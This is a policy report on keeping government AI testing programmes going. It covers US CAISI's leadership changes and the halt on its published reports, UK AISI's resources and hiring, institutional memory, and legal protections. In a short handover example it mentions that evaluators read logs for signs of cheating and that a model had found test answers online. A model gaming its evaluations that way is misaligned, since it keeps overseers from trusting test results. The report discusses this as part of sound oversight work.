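The third name came between mid-August and early November 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

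### Three leaders in three months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Mitchell reported that the plan for who would direct the centre had changed, and a correction to the article withdrew its earlier statement that Burns would leave altogether.

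His replacement, Chris Fall, had previously run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited press reports that the White House had forced out both men.

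Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head while keeping his main job. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, the centre still had none, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

At least three directors have left in the 34 months since Kelly's appointment, so the average stay is at most about 11 months, or 17 excluding Burns's four days. Under the example programme's assumption of a three-year average stay, the chance of two directors leaving within three months would be about 0.3%. The model does not fit this case because the White House could remove a director at any time.

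The officials above the centre changed too. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, stepped down in March, and by July nobody had replaced him. In November the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, became temporary head of the White House cyber office while the nominee for the post awaited Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

### Money, staff and agreements

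The centre still receives $10 million a year. In 2026 it also had half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brought its total to about $15 million. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much. The ratios differ because only Transformer's includes the loan, and both imply that AISI receives $80 million to $90 million.

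AISI also has more than three times the staff of the American centre, which would have about 30 people if AISI employs slightly more than 100. The Associated Press reports that people have left the centre but doesn't say how many or why. In a team that small, even a few departures would matter.

Transformer reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American centre found. This may reflect the difference in resources, but companies choose what to publish, and the centre may pass on some of its findings privately.

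The centre's agreements with companies have been more stable than its leadership. In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. Testing seems to have continued, based on what sources told Transformer that summer.

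### The halt in published reports

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invited companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before wider release. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber defence agency to build a classified system for measuring models' hacking abilities. The centre's own remit covers unclassified evaluations.

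A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, then head of the White House cyber office, had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The instruction came amid concern that criminals or hostile states could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyber attacks or biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing models for the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work the centre was already doing.

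The halt was only partial. On 17 July the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it judged probably the most capable such model at its release (CAISI, 2026). Six days later, the centre and AISI published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

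Both reports covered Chinese models, whose weaknesses the US government has less reason to keep quiet. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan required the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna wrote that even the reports on Chinese models had become narrower, with the latest evaluations leaving this out. The main findings on GLM-5.2 do cover only its abilities, safeguards and security.

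By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. It then issued draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Comments were open until 22 February. The guidance covers methods and reports no results for any model. Executive Gov reported that the centre had issued a similar draft on automated tests earlier in the year, so the halt seems to apply mainly to findings about particular models.

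Members of Congress from both parties objected. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with the centre. In August Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal of the directors, the deleted web pages and the blocked reports, and requested answers by 1 September. The recipients were not obliged to reply to either letter. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

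### The informal line to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The conversations they described were still going on, so the arrangement may change.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings on cyber security or biological weapons to please AI companies. The centre had little protection against this even before the new arrangement, since the White House had already removed a director and halted its reports. Publication was the main safeguard, because outside researchers could check the results and notice when a report was missing. Without it, they cannot tell whether anyone has altered a finding.

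Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The June dispute over Anthropic's models gives this argument some support. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before the government barred foreign users, and Fall received a technical briefing. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest between people with access to the president, including Sacks, the chief of staff and the treasury secretary. The centre's place in the Commerce Department had given it little influence. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, and did not name the centre among the agencies involved.

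The centre could gain influence and lose independence at the same time. A permanent director, a larger budget or a resumption of model reports would be signs that the arrangement was helping, but none had appeared by the Associated Press's report of 8 November. The arrangement's informality is also a problem. With nothing in writing, Congress cannot easily find out who gives the centre instructions, and the next White House official can ignore the arrangement. Congress could settle this by law, and in June a House committee worked on a bill that would give the centre a statutory basis.

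### Separating the causes

The centre has faced a change of governing party, frequent changes of director and a small budget. The dates help to separate their effects, which are easily blamed on just one of them.

The change of party can explain most of what happened in 2025, including the lost executive order, the threatened dismissals and the first new name, but it explains the halt in June 2026 poorly. Under Trump, the centre published evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and another DeepSeek model on 1 May 2026. The halt came more than 16 months after the change of party, when the centre still had Republican supporters such as Budd.

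Lewis's study also makes the centre's survival less surprising. In his data, termination rates rose under a president from a different party and under one-party control of Congress and the White House. Both conditions have applied since January 2025. Multiplying his average rate by both factors gives a termination rate of about 13% a year, which would still leave the centre nearly a four in five chance of lasting until December 2026. The calculation is rough because Lewis did not study units this small.

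Turnover among directors cannot have started the halt, since Fall was in office when the instruction came. The White House removed Burns and also stopped the reports, so the two events probably share a cause. Turnover may have made the halt harder to resist. Fall had been in the post for less than two months, on what officials later called a temporary basis, and Raman also has to run the rest of NIST. Richardson and colleagues argue that staff hold back under a temporary head. That would apply here, though evidence that testing continued suggests the effect on daily work was limited.

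The centre's budget was small before, during and after the halt, so it cannot explain why publication stopped in June. Releasing a finished report also costs little. The small budget better explains why the centre has found so few weaknesses in leading models, and perhaps some of the departures. It may also have made the centre easier to ignore.

The most likely trigger was the arrival of models whose hacking abilities alarmed the government, together with a struggle over which officials should control the response. A different administration might also have restricted some results. Lutnick had been commerce secretary for over a year by then, but that did not protect the centre, because the instruction came from the White House.

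Britain has had more ministerial turnover than the United States but less disruption to AISI's work. Three cabinet ministers responsible for AISI have left their post since April 2023, while the United States has changed its commerce secretary once. AISI's directors have stayed longer on average, and it has six to eight times the money and more than three times the staff of the American centre. It has kept publishing research on models' hacking abilities, so the arrival of dangerous models did not by itself force a halt. Both bodies moved closer to the head of government in 2026, but Burnham announced AISI's move publicly, while the American arrangement became known through anonymous former officials. Because AISI had both more money and stronger political support, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

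## Keeping people and knowledge in place

No programme head could have stopped the White House from halting the American centre's reports, or Burnham from closing DSIT, but heads have more influence over whether their staff can still do the work afterwards. That depends on institutional memory, which is what an organisation still knows and can do after the people who learned it have left.

### Where the knowledge is

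Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public administration, named four places where organisations keep what they have learned: the heads of current staff, files, routines and culture. Cosstick (2021), in *Is institutional memory in decline?*, calls this list particularly influential. An AI testing programme also keeps knowledge in its software and in outside bodies.

Suppose a programme tested a model's hacking skills last year. The score is on file, the software can run the same tasks again, and someone routinely reads the logs for signs of cheating before the team reports a result. But perhaps only one engineer remembers that the team dropped four tasks because a model had found the answers online. If she leaves, a later team may put those tasks back.

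*Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?* (Corbett, Grube and colleagues, 2017) argues that governments rely too much on files. It draws on 40 interviews about four policies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and found that officials usually learned about past work by talking to someone before reading the documents.

One of the four was a British plan, begun in 2006, to make all new homes zero carbon by 2016. The Zero Carbon Hub, which government and industry funded jointly, did much of the technical work. When ministers dropped the policy in 2015, some money went to keeping the hub's publications online, and its directors formed a company that carried on much of the work. This preserved the knowledge but did not bring the policy back.

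Relying on outsiders can leave a government without expertise of its own. When the Australian state of Victoria required every home to have a smart electricity meter, it left the job to the power companies. A consumer advocate told the researchers that in energy policy the industry has all the expertise and the government has none. AI companies will likewise retain knowledge of how a government tested their models, so a testing programme needs to keep its own record.

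### How governments lose it

*Institutional Amnesia* (Pollitt, 2000) describes four ways in which records fail: nobody writes the information down, somebody loses it, staff cannot find it quickly, or it is available but nobody thinks to look. An official at the European Commission told Pollitt that staff had no time to consult its archives of past evaluations, and that some did not know the archives existed. Pollitt blames frequent reorganisation, changes of software, shorter careers and management fashions that treat the past as irrelevant. His evidence is a collection of examples, and he acknowledges that nobody had measured how common the problem was.

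The British homelessness team is an extreme example. The MJ, a local government magazine, reported that the department responsible for housing lost almost the entire team in the three years from 2010. If "almost the entire team" means nine people in ten, and they left independently, their average stay was about 16 months. With an average stay of three years, 37% of the team would have remained at the end of that period.

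Sasse's *The government is right to want to reduce civil service turnover* quotes Lord Freud, welfare minister from 2010 to 2016, as saying that he saw the third, fourth and fifth generation of officials in a single area, with "no corporate knowledge retained". Five generations in his six and a half years would mean a change about every 20 months.

In a study that included 100 interviews, Alastair Stark of the University of Queensland examined what governments did after four public inquiries, into floods in England, an earthquake in New Zealand, bushfires in Australia and the SARS outbreak in Canada. ANZSOG's *Why government agencies forget* (2019), a summary from a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, reports that central departments forgot fastest because ambitious officials passed through them quickly, while expert agencies forgot least because specialists stayed and saw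 preserving the lessons as part of their job.

AISI is now an expert body inside a central department. Its testers may retain their knowledge while the policy officials around them keep changing. In 2019 the Institute for Government reported that the Cabinet Office was losing a quarter of its staff each year. Pollitt quotes a manager at an earlier British agency who had to justify the same funding to the parent department every year because the department's staff kept changing.

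Dennis Grube, one of Corbett's co-authors, doubts that civil servants ever had the long memories that people now miss. An official report criticised rapid turnover as early as 1968. In 2021 Grube said that researchers "don't really know what happens when institutional memory changes in government". Stark, Gajural and colleagues have since used 1,608 survey responses and 75 interviews, in *Institutional Amnesia and Public Administration*, to show that forgetting leads officials to recycle old ideas and to relearn how to find information. Forgetting can also help by making people more willing to tackle an old problem.

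### A handover procedure for the example programme

The following steps for the example programme, with its 100 specialists, draw on this research, but none of the studies tested them together.

The programme head should start by listing everything that only one or two people know or can do. Besides passwords and contracts, the list might include which engineer at each company can fix a broken connection to a model. If specialists stay three years on average, each has a 28% chance of leaving within a year.

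| People who know each item | Chance that all of them leave within a year | Items lost in a year, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 8 or 9 |
| 2 | 8% | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 2% | Fewer than 1 |

Teaching a second person prevents about six losses a year, and teaching a third prevents fewer than two more. The figures assume that people leave independently, so they understate the losses in a reorganisation.

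The next step is to record decisions when they are made, not when somebody resigns. A page is enough for the decision, the reasons for it, the alternatives the team rejected, and the evidence that would justify a change. Pollitt notes that electronic records often lose the purpose and circumstances of a document, which readers need to judge how far to trust it. For an AI test, the note should cover how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, and which tasks the team left out.

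The programme should publish its methods wherever that is safe, so that outsiders can find mistakes and a later team can recover the methods if the government loses its copy.

Incoming and outgoing staff should also overlap. With an average stay of three years, about 33 of the 100 specialists will leave each year, and a month's overlap for each would take just under 3% of the programme's staff time. Hiring the successor early enough is harder than finding that time. Where it is impossible, a recorded conversation with the person leaving is a quick substitute, though Sasse found that very few departments held exit interviews. The programme should also try not to lose its head and its senior official at about the same time. A New Zealand manager told Corbett and colleagues that routines can outlast individuals "so long as everybody doesn't change at once".

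The last step is a one-page brief for a new minister, listing only the decisions that cannot wait and what will happen if nobody makes them. For the example programme it might look like this:

| Decision | Needed by | If the minister does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a testing agreement with one company | Week 3 | The programme misses the company's next model |
| Extend 12 specialists' contracts | Week 6 | They accept other jobs |
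| Open the next round of research grants | Week 10 | Universities wait another year |

Next year's research priorities can wait until the minister has visited the programme and met the staff. The brief could also ask the minister to let the senior official renew existing agreements for six months. That would keep them from lapsing by accident while leaving the minister free to end any of them.

### Testing whether the handover worked

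A programme can check all this once a year by having two or three recent recruits repeat last year's evaluation without help. The head gives them the files, the software and a model that the programme tested last year. An open-weight model is best, because no company can withdraw it. After running the tests, the recruits write down the reasons for the main design choices, and somebody who worked on the original evaluation checks their answers.

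The old and new teams' scores will not match exactly. If a model solved 40 of 100 tasks last year, chance alone could move the new score by up to about 14 percentage points. Running every task ten times both times cuts that to about four points. A larger difference suggests that the old team did something it never wrote down.

If the recruits cannot run the tests, the problem is in the files or the software. If they get the right score but cannot explain the design, they will not know when the tests have stopped measuring what matters. This second failure is easy to miss because the programme will keep producing normal-looking results.

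### What is different about AI testing

Much of the knowledge gained from a testing programme is confidential. Companies share unreleased models in confidence, and publishing a weakness before the company has fixed it would help attackers. Outside researchers therefore cannot preserve this knowledge as they can published methods. At least two people should have access to every restricted file, and each file should have a date for reviewing whether to publish it.

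Security clearance makes it harder to find the second person. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the basic levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, and not every role needs vetting. But a specialist who moves to Britain for a two-year post may not qualify for clearance until the contract is ending.

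Relations with companies depend heavily on individuals. Because testing is voluntary, a company's engineers can reply more slowly to someone they do not know. The departing contact should introduce the successor while both are working on a test, and every company should have at least two contacts in the programme. Leung moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair of AISI, so her successors can still consult her, although she has less time for them.

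Pay also makes it hard to keep staff. Sasse reported that British officials could raise their pay by 10% by changing teams, while their managers could offer little to those who stayed. AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the normal salary, but it still pays less than AI companies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI's careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director.

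The methods also go out of date. Suppose the hardest task in a set of hacking tests is eight times as long as the longest task that models can now reliably complete. If the length models can handle doubles every five months, as AISI's latest figures suggest, they will reliably complete the hardest task in 15 months. When a team replaces a set of tests, it should run the old and new sets on the same models at least once, or nobody will be able to compare results from before and after the change.

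Even the five-month figure needs an explanation for newcomers, because AISI's earlier estimate was eight months, as Computer Weekly reported. A new team that finds both numbers has to know whether the models sped up or the institute changed its method.

### AISI's recruitment rules

By law, the British civil service must appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule, can make exceptions for urgent or highly specialised work. AISI asked the Commission for help in 2024 because leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying.

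The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a trial of a new arrangement called "Class Approvals". AISI could hire a small number of people without a full competition if the roles fitted agreed limits and candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, then let AISI's department make more such appointments, and has since extended the approach to other organisations.

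The arrangement seems to have worked for recruitment. The AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, according to its advertisement for a director, *Director AISI*. Narayan's "more than 100" probably counts only the technical staff.

Keeping people is harder under these rules. Stuart (2024), head of the Commission, reminded departments that they could approve exceptions of up to two years themselves for posts below the senior grade Pay Band 2. Owen, in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, explains that longer appointments need the Commission's approval. Its approval is also needed for any salary at or above the bottom of Pay Band 2, then £97,000, and for a second exception for the same person within 12 months.

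If the example programme hired all 100 specialists on two-year terms, an average of 50 contracts would end each year. If it hired them all in its first few months, all 100 contracts would end at about the same time, perhaps just as a new minister arrived. Sasse (2019) says in *First degree churn* that most people become fully productive after about a year and stay so for about three. On that rough guide, a two-year appointment gives the programme about one fully productive year from each specialist.

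The head should therefore spread out the end dates, ask for extensions at least six months early, and hold open competitions for permanent posts while the temporary staff can still apply. The department also needs to name someone responsible for the exceptions. The Commission agreed AISI's larger allowance with DSIT, which no longer exists, and arrangements like this are easily lost when departments are reorganised.

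### Inspect and the playbook

AISI made Inspect open source in May 2024. The software runs a model through a set of tasks, scores the results and keeps detailed logs, so another team can run the same test later. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made tests.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute also published the methods and infrastructure around the software. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides them into five layers: designing tests, isolating models that might do damage, connecting securely to the companies' systems, giving researchers somewhere to work, and running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

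Inspect is probably AISI's best protection against losing what it knows. Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and METR, an American one, has built its testing platform on Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to the code. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, also founded another organisation, Meridian Labs. If the British government closed AISI, many people outside it could still maintain and use the software.

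The playbook offers weaker protection. AISI calls it a "snapshot" and promises to update it, but that depends on someone having the time. A new team could use it to rebuild the equipment, but would still need AISI's records to learn why it chose particular tests, what it found in unreleased models, and whom to call at each company.

### Would longer tenure solve the problem?

Keeping ministers in place longer would reduce the need for handovers. In 2011 the Institute for Government proposed minimum terms of three years for secretaries of state and two for junior ministers. Its *For how long should ministers be in place?* reports that civil servants had told its researchers that a minister could achieve nothing in 18 months, but that three or four years was "a bit long because you come round to things you have done before". In 2013 a Commons committee wanted cabinet ministers to serve a full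 five-year parliament.

Prime ministers have mostly ignored such advice. The Independent's *Commons committee wants training for ministers* reports that Downing Street saw reshuffles as a way to keep ministers in line and make the government look fresh to voters. Michael Heseltine, a former deputy prime minister, called them part of the "currency of politics". The same committee had praised David Cameron for his restraint. But by Andrews's count for the Institute for Government, six departments were on their third secretary of state by the end of his first term, while six others had kept the same one throughout.

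Germany changes ministers much less often than Britain, partly because its governments are coalitions and the party leaders must agree on changes. From 1949 to 2011 it had 15 economics ministers, while Britain had 35 in equivalent posts. A British prime minister with a majority has no coalition partner to persuade, so a minimum term for ministers would be only a promise to give up the useful power to move them.

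Longer ministerial terms would also help the example programme less than halving the delay after each change of minister. If every minister served exactly three years, the programme would have 3.3 changes in ten years instead of five. Under the earlier assumptions, the work it loses to delay would fall from 3% to 2% in the mild case and from 12.5% to 8% in the worst. Halving the delay instead would cut the losses to 1.6% and 6%, and a good handover might achieve that without the prime minister's help.

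Long service has benefits. David Lidington was Europe minister for six years, by the end of which he had been in post longer than any of his officials. James Brokenshire, after several years at the Home Office, could tell officials that the department had already tried an idea without success. Durrant's *Former ministers recognise the importance of staying in one job* reports both cases. Junior ministers can also be the ones who stay. Lord Sainsbury was science minister for eight years under five trade secretaries. Narayan has similarly been responsible for AISI for longer than de Zoete has been its director.

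But a minimum term also protects bad ministers. Chris Grayling spent about three years each as justice secretary and transport secretary. He was criticised for policy failures in both jobs, but still argued that he had needed more time. Durrant accepts that leaving a poor minister in place can do more harm than a reshuffle. Officials can also stay too long. Sasse found that this was the usual problem outside London, where staff became less productive because they had no chance of promotion.

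Stark warns in *Institutional Amnesia in Government* that long memories can also stop people from trying again. This is a particular risk in AI testing, where a method that failed on last year's models may work on this year's. A record of a failure should therefore give the date and the models involved, so that a later team can judge whether to try the method again.

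## Protecting a programme through law, legal form and money

A good handover preserves a programme's knowledge, but a minister can still close the example programme without a vote in Parliament. Law, legal form and secure funding can make closure slower, more public and more expensive. None of them can prevent it, and each has drawbacks.

### Why people doubt a ten-year promise

A government can announce a ten-year testing programme in good faith, but whoever holds office in year six will decide whether to continue it. This commitment problem takes away part of the promise's value from the start, because specialists, universities and AI companies know the programme may not last. Some specialists will turn down the job, and a company may put little effort into an arrangement it expects to lapse.

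The problem can arise even when the same people stay in charge. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that the best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to follow once people have acted on the announcement. Suppose a government persuades companies to hand over unreleased models for testing by promising to keep the results confidential. Once it has the results, it may want to publish the worst of them. Companies that foresee this will share less.

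Greasley and Hanretty say the problem is especially severe in British-style systems, where Parliament can repeal any law and one party usually has a majority. In the United States, a repeal needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

Legal protection therefore works by making a promise harder to break. If each of the example programme's five new ministers had a 10% chance of closing it, it would have a 59% chance of outlasting them all. If requiring a vote in Parliament cut each minister's chance of closing it to 3%, the programme's chance of survival would rise to 86%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a modest obstacle can matter when a programme has to survive several ministers in turn.

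Some promises are about how a body behaves rather than how long it lasts. Greasley and Hanretty give the example of the Arts Council for England, which awards grants at arm's length so that ministers cannot favour their friends. A testing programme needs promises about both its behaviour and its survival. The American centre, for example, still existed in 2026, but the White House stopped it from publishing most of its findings about particular models.

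### Five forms compared

The example programme could take any of the forms below, though the executive order is an American device. In Britain the prime minister can create or move a unit by announcement. The set-up times are rough estimates, based partly on Britain's AISI, the American centre, and ARIA, the British research agency discussed below.

| Form | Time to set up | Who can end it | Freedom over pay and methods | Power to obtain models |
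|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a department | Weeks to months | The minister | Civil service pay rules, with exceptions; the minister can redirect the work | None |
| Unit under an executive order | Weeks to months | The president or a successor, with a signature | Federal pay rules; the White House can redirect the work | Only what existing laws allow |
| Arm's-length body without its own Act | Months to two years | Ministers, often after a review | More say over methods; ministers usually control pay | None |
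| Body with a statutory basis | Two to three years | Parliament, or ministers if the Act lets them | Whatever the Act allows | Only if the Act grants it |
| Legal duties on companies | One to several years, often followed by a delay before they apply | The legislature; ministers can also neglect enforcement | Depends on which body enforces them | Yes, if the law requires access |

The legal forms that are quickest to set up are also the easiest to end. An executive order can do a little more than the table shows, because it can use powers that Congress has already granted. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report their safety tests. That requirement ended when Trump revoked the order, although the testing centre survived.

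A statutory basis and legal duties on companies solve different problems, and a programme may need both. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI depends on companies' goodwill, and a body with its own Act but no power over companies would still do so. If companies had legal duties but the government had no testing team, the government would receive documents it could not check.

California, New York and Illinois already impose duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. None of these duties gives a government testing team access to a model before release. How much they achieve will depend on officials' later decisions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines these decisions for California's law.

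State laws help continuity because they stay in force when the president changes, but Congress can override them. A draft bill from the summer, the Great American AI Act, could have displaced all three, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### ARIA and its ten-year clause

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research that is likely to fail. The government announced the idea in December 2019 and promised £800 million, and Parliament passed the Act on 24 February 2022, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). ARIA did not legally exist until January 2023, just over three years after the announcement, whereas AISI went from a funding announcement to a working institute in seven months.

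Section 8 of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 allows a minister to dissolve ARIA by regulations, but not within ten years of the Act's passing. After February 2032, a minister who wants to dissolve ARIA must consult it and then win a vote in each House of Parliament.

Section 8 is a delayed power to close ARIA, although people often describe it as a ten-year shield. A minister needs a new Act to dissolve ARIA until 2032 and only two votes afterwards. Without section 8, a minister would always need a new Act. The clause's value is mostly political, because Parliament wrote down how long it expected ARIA to have, and anyone who wants to close it sooner must explain what has changed.

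The Act gives ministers several ways to weaken ARIA without dissolving it. The secretary of state "may" make grants to ARIA, so a minister could make none. Ministers can attach conditions to the money, and staff pay needs their consent. They can remove ARIA's non-executive board members on any grounds they consider appropriate.

ARIA must also obey any direction that a minister considers necessary or expedient for national security. That exception is narrow for an agency that funds research on, say, plant biology, but it would cover most of the work of a body that tests whether AI models can help someone build a weapon. A law that copied the ARIA Act for a testing programme would therefore need a tighter version.

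Other parts of the design do protect the agency's judgement. ARIA's chair appoints its executives, and a minister can block an appointment only on national security grounds. The minister chose the first chief executive, but the chair appoints later ones, who can serve at most two terms of up to five years each. The Act also gives responsibility to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, so nobody had to amend it when Sunak moved science from the business department to DSIT in 2023 or when Burnham moved it back in 2026.

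Four prime ministers have left office since the Act passed, and ARIA is still funding research, as *Risky business* (2026), a profile in the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood, showed in October. The Act has not prevented changes in ARIA's leadership or criticism from politicians. The first chief executive, Ilan Gur, has left, and Research Agenda's *The briefing · Tuesday 20 October 2026* (2026) covered the departure of the first chair, Matt Clifford. After pressure from the House of Lords over ARIA's partnerships with American investors, Gur's successor, Kathleen Fisher, said that keeping science firms in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

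This is limited evidence that the clause works, because no government seems to have tried to close ARIA, and a new agency with a few hundred million pounds to give to universities and companies has plenty of supporters.

### The Climate Change Act

The Climate Change Act 2008, which has been tested for longer, set a target for cutting Britain's greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 and required the government to set five-year limits, called carbon budgets, about 12 years in advance. An independent committee recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers may reject its advice on a budget, but they must publish their reasons.

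Ministers decide how to meet the carbon budgets. They can choose wind farms, nuclear power or home insulation, and change their minds, provided total emissions stay within the budget. They can also tighten the target without a new Act, as in 2019, when Parliament approved a short order raising it from an 80% cut to net zero.

Britain had 11 energy secretaries between the Act's passing and the 2024 election, an average of about 17 months each, and responsibility passed through three departments. The target, the budgets and the committee outlasted all 11 ministers. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the government's plan for meeting the budgets was unlawful. Ministers had to write another, and the court rejected that one too in 2024.

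The Act has no fines for missing a budget, and a court can only order ministers to produce a lawful plan. The Act has also survived in good part because the parties agreed on it, with only three MPs voting against the bill in its final Commons vote. That agreement has broken down. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act, and Reform UK also campaigns against net zero. Neither party has the votes to repeal it in this Parliament, but if one of them wins the next general election, an ordinary majority will be enough to end both the target and the committee.

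A law like this seems to hold up well under ministers who are busy, new or mildly unenthusiastic, and most of the five changes of minister expected for the example programme will bring in ministers of this kind. It gives much less protection against a party that has won an election after campaigning to abolish it.

### Proposals to put the British and American testing bodies in law

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the government would legislate the following year to make companies' testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. He published no such bill before he left the post, and AISI still has no law of its own.

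The nearest British proposal is the clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems. In October the government also said it would consider using the bill's rules to identify serious AI incidents and near misses, and would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). A government could pass all these powers and duties and still leave AISI as a unit that the next prime minister could move or close. Narayan argues that laws achieve little without institutions to enforce them, which is a good reason to put AISI in the bill too.

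The American proposals are more advanced. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the testing centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032. That is twice the centre's present budget and about a quarter of AISI's. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient". He proposed amendments to authorise $100 million and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both.

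The full House had apparently not voted on the bill by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again in the next one.

A similar measure in the Great American AI Act draft would have the commerce secretary appoint the centre's director, according to DLA Piper. That would probably not have kept Collin Burns or Chris Fall in the job in 2026, since the White House could still have pressed the secretary to replace them. A law that merely established the centre would not have prevented the halt in publication either. Only a duty to publish, with a narrow list of exceptions, would have made the June instruction unlawful.

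*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer bills that would give the Commerce Department much more power. All three would create a regulator in the department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for the checking.

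The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November and are still asking for comments (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

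Congress has been slow to pass binding AI legislation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and that AI executives later signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" a few weeks before the accord, so it depends on him keeping his current view. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

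Democrats will control Congress from January, which should make it harder for the executive to close the centre if Lewis's findings on divided government still apply. A new law will probably need Trump's signature. Stronger powers would also make turnover matter more. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could stop a model's release, so a change of secretary would matter far more to companies and everyone else than it does while testing is voluntary.

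### Money

A law that creates a body does not guarantee its funding. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so the office still exists in law but has no staff or budget. Any protection for the example programme therefore has to cover the budget separately.

British departments usually get budgets for several years at a time in a spending review. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29, though Parliament still approves the money every year. A department can also move funds between its own programmes, so a unit can lose money without any public decision. In the United States, Congress normally decides spending annually, and a law that authorises $20 million provides no money unless Congress also appropriates it.

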